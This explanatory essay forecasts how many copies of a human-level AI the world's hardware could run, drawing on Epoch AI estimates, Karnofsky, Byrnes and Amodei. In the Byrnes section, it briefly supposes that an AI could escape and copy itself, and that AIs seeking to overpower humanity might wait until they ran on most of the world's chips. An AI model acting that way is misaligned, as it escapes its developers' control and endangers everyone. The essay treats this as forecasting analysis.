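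Epoch AI notes that developers can use more training compute to reduce the compute needed to run a model, but only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. Within that range, a company that plans to run many copies has good reason to pay for more training. The first human-level system might be inefficient and need to think for a long time, but its developer would have a strong incentive to make it more efficient.

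Finnveden calculated in 2023 that if the world had enough hardware to train a model, it would also have enough to generate at least 23 million tokens per second with that model, unless models learned to make better use of their data. That is far more tokens each second than there are AI researchers, so AIs could contribute more to AI research than all the humans in the field even if each token were worth much less than a second of a researcher's time. They would make up the difference by thinking for longer, splitting problems into small pieces, or generating many solutions and keeping the best.

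On this view, AIs could have a large impact despite the handicap. If 10 tokens per second counts as one person, 23 million tokens per second equals 2.3 million people, and a 100-fold discount reduces that to the work of 23,000. Finnveden acknowledges that the argument depends on numbers or speed making up for a lack of intelligence. If they can't, people will go on doing most of the research until some AI is good enough, and after that the AIs would far surpass people.

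### How fast the handicap shrinks

Later AI systems should cost less to run than the first human-level system of the same ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a direct reply to Ord, estimates that the cost falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a complicated job that cost $50,000 with the first AI able to do it could cost $500 two years later. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found the same range using historical prices for running benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance.

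A later estimate of how fast prices are falling is higher, at 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games. Answering a question from a hard science exam at 75% accuracy cost 30 cents with o3. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did it for a twenty-fifth of a cent.

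A 100-fold handicap disappears in about 1.8 years at 13-fold a year, or nearly three years at 5-fold. It could disappear in less than 1.8 years, because Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a score, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. But part of that early drop may come from companies giving up the premium they charge for something new, which wouldn't let the same chips run more copies.

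Benchmarks probably overstate the trend as well. Epoch AI points out that distilled models do disproportionately well on them and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a quality-adjusted price index from the posted prices of 3,208 models. The index fell by 0.73 log points a year, so prices roughly halved each year. At that pace, a 100-fold handicap would take more than six years to disappear. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into the training data, the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, so even this slower estimate is far from settled. The price buyers paid per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

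Zhu and Roodman and Bye are partly measuring different things. Someone who only needs the performance of earlier models, and always switches to the cheapest model that provides it, gets something like the 13-fold fall, while someone who always buys the newest model may see no fall at all. The first case matters more for Karnofsky's scenario because human level is a fixed target, but the number of copies that could run when AI first reaches that level could be a hundredth of the number two years later.

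### What a headcount leaves out

Even a correct headcount would be an incomplete summary of what the machines could do, because it leaves out how fast each one thinks. In the *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario by a group of forecasters, a leading company runs about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second, by the end of 2027. If a person thinks at 10 words per second, the copies match the output of 50 million people. But each copy could also finish a year-long chain of reasoning in about a week, which 50 million people could not do.

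A copy that runs all year works 8,760 hours, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee. If each hour is equally productive, Karnofsky's 317 million copy-years are worth about 1.4 billion years of full-time work. His comparison with the world's working-age population doesn't adjust for this difference in hours, and this omission alone makes his estimate too low by a factor of about four.

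Counting FLOP can mislead in either direction, because a chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory before it can use them. Epoch AI reports that memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch data, often limits running AI more than computing speed does. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A shortage of fast memory also limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from memory shipments to estimate how many agents future chips could support.

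Calling an AI "human-level" also averages over very uneven skills. An AI may do one job far better than any person and fail at another that most people find easy. GovAI suggests taking jobs one at a time and asking whether the first system to do each job better than a human costs more or less than that human's wage. This gives a different number of human-equivalents for every job, and when a business needs several kinds of work done, the AI's weakest skill may delay the rest.

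A million copies can answer a million customers at once, but some work, such as writing a single proof, can't be split among them. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* argues that even millions of virtual researchers might make limited progress if nobody can divide and coordinate their work and combine the results. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, interprets the available experiments similarly, finding that extra agents finish many problems sooner but that their benefit on harder problems often diminishes very quickly.

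Unlike a person, a model can take in a long text almost at once. Finnveden suggests that it could therefore split into ten copies, follow ten lines of thought and then read all the results nearly instantly. How much this helps probably depends on the task. Ordinary remote jobs split up well, but inventing a new technology is harder to divide. For that work, a few fast copies might be worth more than millions of slow ones.

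## How much hardware would be free to run copies

By the time a developer has a human-level AI to copy, it has already used the training compute that Karnofsky's estimate relies on. One reader asked him whether the developer would still have the machines. A developer that had rented its servers would have to pay for them again, and if it had spent 99% of its budget on training, it could afford to run only about 1% as many copies as Karnofsky estimated.

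Karnofsky replied that the argument requires somebody to have twice the resources used for training. He expected this to happen quickly, because investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it had worked, and computation would keep getting cheaper. Even the reader's 1% would be enough for 3.2 million copy-years on Karnofsky's inputs.

The leading independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, do rent, and they own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But a final training run takes up far less than 99% of their budgets. Epoch AI puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 at about $400 million, while OpenAI's compute bill for 2024 was about $7 billion, or 17 times as much. Paying for the same amount of computation again is a minor expense for a company in that position.

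If copies kept learning from every token they read and wrote, each would need three times as much computation, so the same machines could run only a third as many.

### The fleet behind a training run

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), drawing on media accounts, reports that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. In 2025 the company split its compute about evenly between research and development, which includes training, and running models for users. A developer could use all of its compute to run copies, but it would have to stop its research and cut off its customers.

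In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy using only the chips that ran its models. These were equivalent to about 480,000 H100s, or about 44% of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI used the chips' speed and the likely size of GPT-5 to calculate an output of 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on ChatGPT's traffic of about 4 billion messages a day, was about 20 trillion tokens. The combined estimate had a median of 19 trillion.

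Epoch AI again used two methods to convert tokens into workers. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, the same output would equal that of 2.4 to 24 million people. The combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

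These workers can do only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees. The estimate is still a useful check on Karnofsky's running cost. The 480,000 H100s perform about 10^25 FLOP a day, enough for 1.2 million copies at 10^14 FLOP/s. Since they run around the clock, they put in the hours of 3.5 million people working eight-hour days, half of Epoch AI's median. At the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s, the machines could run only about 100,000 copies. (Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000.)

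On the same figures, each H100 delivers about 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s when running models, so it could run about 2.4 of Karnofsky's copies. The table applies this ratio to Epoch AI's estimates of whole fleets in December 2025.

| Developer | Fleet, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Copies at 10^14 FLOP/s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8 million |
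| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.9 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.4 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.5 million |

The last column is less certain than the intervals indicate, because Epoch AI assumed that chips running models reach anywhere from 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed. Even so, the fleets could clearly run many more copies for a year than the compute from a training run could. Grok 4's training compute could run about 158,000 copies for a year, whereas SpaceXAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could run more than nine times that many.

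Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes nearly the same claim as Karnofsky, but with a lower number. In 2024 he wrote that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances of it", each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that this matched projected cluster sizes for about 2027. He repeated the passage in *The Adolescence of Technology* in 2026. At those speeds, millions of instances would be equivalent to at least tens of millions of people working at normal speed, which is much closer to Karnofsky's estimate.

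The forecast fits the growth in companies' total computing power fairly well. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. If Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run each copy is right, two more years of similar growth would let OpenAI run 67 million copies at human speed by the end of 2027, 6.7 million at ten times human speed, or fewer than a million at 100 times human speed. Amodei also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses, but he offers that figure as an illustration, without a calculation.

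### Whether a developer could take over the world's chips

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that for most purposes even a developer's whole fleet is too small a measure, because the developer could rent more chips. He was criticising forecasters who, like Karnofsky, counted the copies that could run on the hardware used for one training run. If one company had AI that could do any remote job as well as a skilled person, it could turn rented chips directly into revenue. It could therefore outbid every other customer of the cloud companies and use the profits to rent still more.

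The forecasters had already argued that rival developers would compete for the same chips. Byrnes replied that this hardly affects the total number of copies. If two companies with human-level AI bid for a data centre, it will run human-level AI whichever company wins. Competition does limit how many copies one company controls.

Their other arguments are stronger. Long contracts already tie up much of the world's hardware, and a company can't earn huge revenues until customers decide to buy. A government that built or took control of the AI might also refuse to let it run outside its own secure facilities. The forecasters therefore preferred to count one developer's hardware and multiply by two or three if several projects succeeded at about the same time.

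Byrnes accepts that such a period of confinement is possible, but he expects it to last only months. Somebody could steal the model, a competitor could build an equivalent, or the AI could escape and copy itself. He also doubts that the period would matter much unless someone used it to change what came afterwards. This is a good point, especially for Karnofsky's scenario, because AIs that wanted to overpower humanity might have no reason to act while confined to one company's machines, and could wait until they ran on most of the world's.

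Unless the model leaks or escapes, Byrnes's case depends on customers buying quickly and cloud companies being free to sell to the highest bidder. The case for confinement depends on contracts and security holding until something decisive happens.

Events in 2026 give each side some support. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Anthropic then agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI. Including part of a second site, the deal would cost up to $15 billion a year. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. A company whose product is in great demand can evidently outbid others for hardware, even hardware that a competitor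 owns.

Gaining a larger share of the world's AI chips takes time, though. Anthropic's spending on compute reportedly doubled between the first and second quarters, less than its revenue had grown, and its new contracts with Amazon and Google will add capacity over several years. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's operating AI chips, and the five developers in the table together probably used less than half. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% and their compute grew a third faster than the world's total, their share would reach 40% in two and a half years and 80% in about five.

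Human-level AI would presumably bring in money faster than today's models do, so these estimates are probably too slow for Byrnes's scenario. But very few of the chips are idle, and Epoch AI thinks a shortage is likely soon if current trends continue. New copies would have to displace other work, including the work of older AI systems.

Confining the AI to one country's chips would reduce the number of copies much less in the United States than in China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. A US government project using every AI chip in the country could run nearly three-quarters as many copies as a project using every AI chip in the world.

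Counting the world's AI chips instead of one company's fleet raises the number of copies about tenfold. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 equalled about 16 million H100s, or 12 million if installation takes longer than it assumes. Using Karnofsky's figure for the compute each copy needs, 16 million H100s could run about 39 million copies, compared with 4.2 million on OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI's digital-worker method gives a higher figure. Its median, scaled up from 480,000 chips to 16 million, is about 230 million workers, still only for the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

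### Earning money to rent more

If all the world's chips can host only 39 million copies, renting more hardware with the AIs' earnings can't produce the billions that Karnofsky expects. Going beyond 39 million would require making more chips or running more copies on each one.

Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, stresses that a company can copy a program as often as it likes, but every extra computer costs money. For the same reason, he thinks AIs doing AI research could have their quickest effect through software. A more efficient program can run at once on existing chips, while a better chip design helps only with chips made afterwards.

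The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If that growth continued, the stock could host Karnofsky's 317 million copies around the end of 2027 and a billion about a year later. But spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and once the leading developers have taken over most of the existing supply, their compute can't grow faster than the total. Epoch AI calculates that for them to keep quadrupling their compute after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, which would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy.

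The number of copies can grow faster than computing speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by speed. Li found that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for compute, so a unit of compute could support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. The H100-equivalents used in the table don't capture this improvement.

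Li and Bye estimate that the chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best current models. Working nonstop, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. Each agent is one continuously running session, whatever the quality of its work, so these figures don't measure human-equivalents. The chips may come into use later than planned if data centres aren't ready.

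Karnofsky's reinvestment depends on customers paying for the copies' labour, and Li and Bye doubt that anyone will necessarily pay for so much of it. If only 20% of the compute served customers at today's prices, it would have to bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. Even if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Human-level AIs could do far more kinds of work than today's agents, which would increase demand. Lower prices could also attract more buyers, but each copy would then earn less towards renting hardware for the next.

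### A smaller training run and a larger fleet

Cotra's forecasts of the hardware available for training have held up well. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the writer Scott Alexander compares them with later data from Epoch AI and shows that she came close on both the growth of spending and the falling price of computation. She left out the length of training runs, which Epoch AI finds has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

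Her large error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200%, so the compute needed for a given result fell to a third every year. Her main evidence came from image recognition, where the compute needed to match a 2012 program called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimize directly for a system that nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet.

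The faster algorithms improve, the less compute it takes to train a human-level AI. Under Cotra's medium-horizon hypothesis, training would take 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Ten years of improvement at 30% a year would divide that by about 14. Ten years at 200% a year would divide it by 59,000, to 5 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, if improvement didn't reach a limit first. At 10^16 FLOP/s per copy, that much compute could run 1.6 million copies for a year, instead of the 95 billion that 3 × 10^34 FLOP could run. The drop would be smaller if better algorithms also reduced the compute needed to run each copy.

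Longer training runs also make it harder to estimate a developer's hardware from the compute a run used, because the same compute spread over more months needs fewer machines. Epoch AI expects the trend towards longer runs to end around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense.

None of this makes the developer's fleet smaller. Suppose OpenAI reached human level at the end of 2027 with a training run of 10^28 FLOP, a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure, and each copy needed his 10^14 FLOP/s. Dividing the first number by the second, as Karnofsky does, would give enough compute to run 3.2 million copies for a year. If the company had quadrupled its fleet in each of the two previous years, it could run 67 million copies for a year, about 21 times as many.
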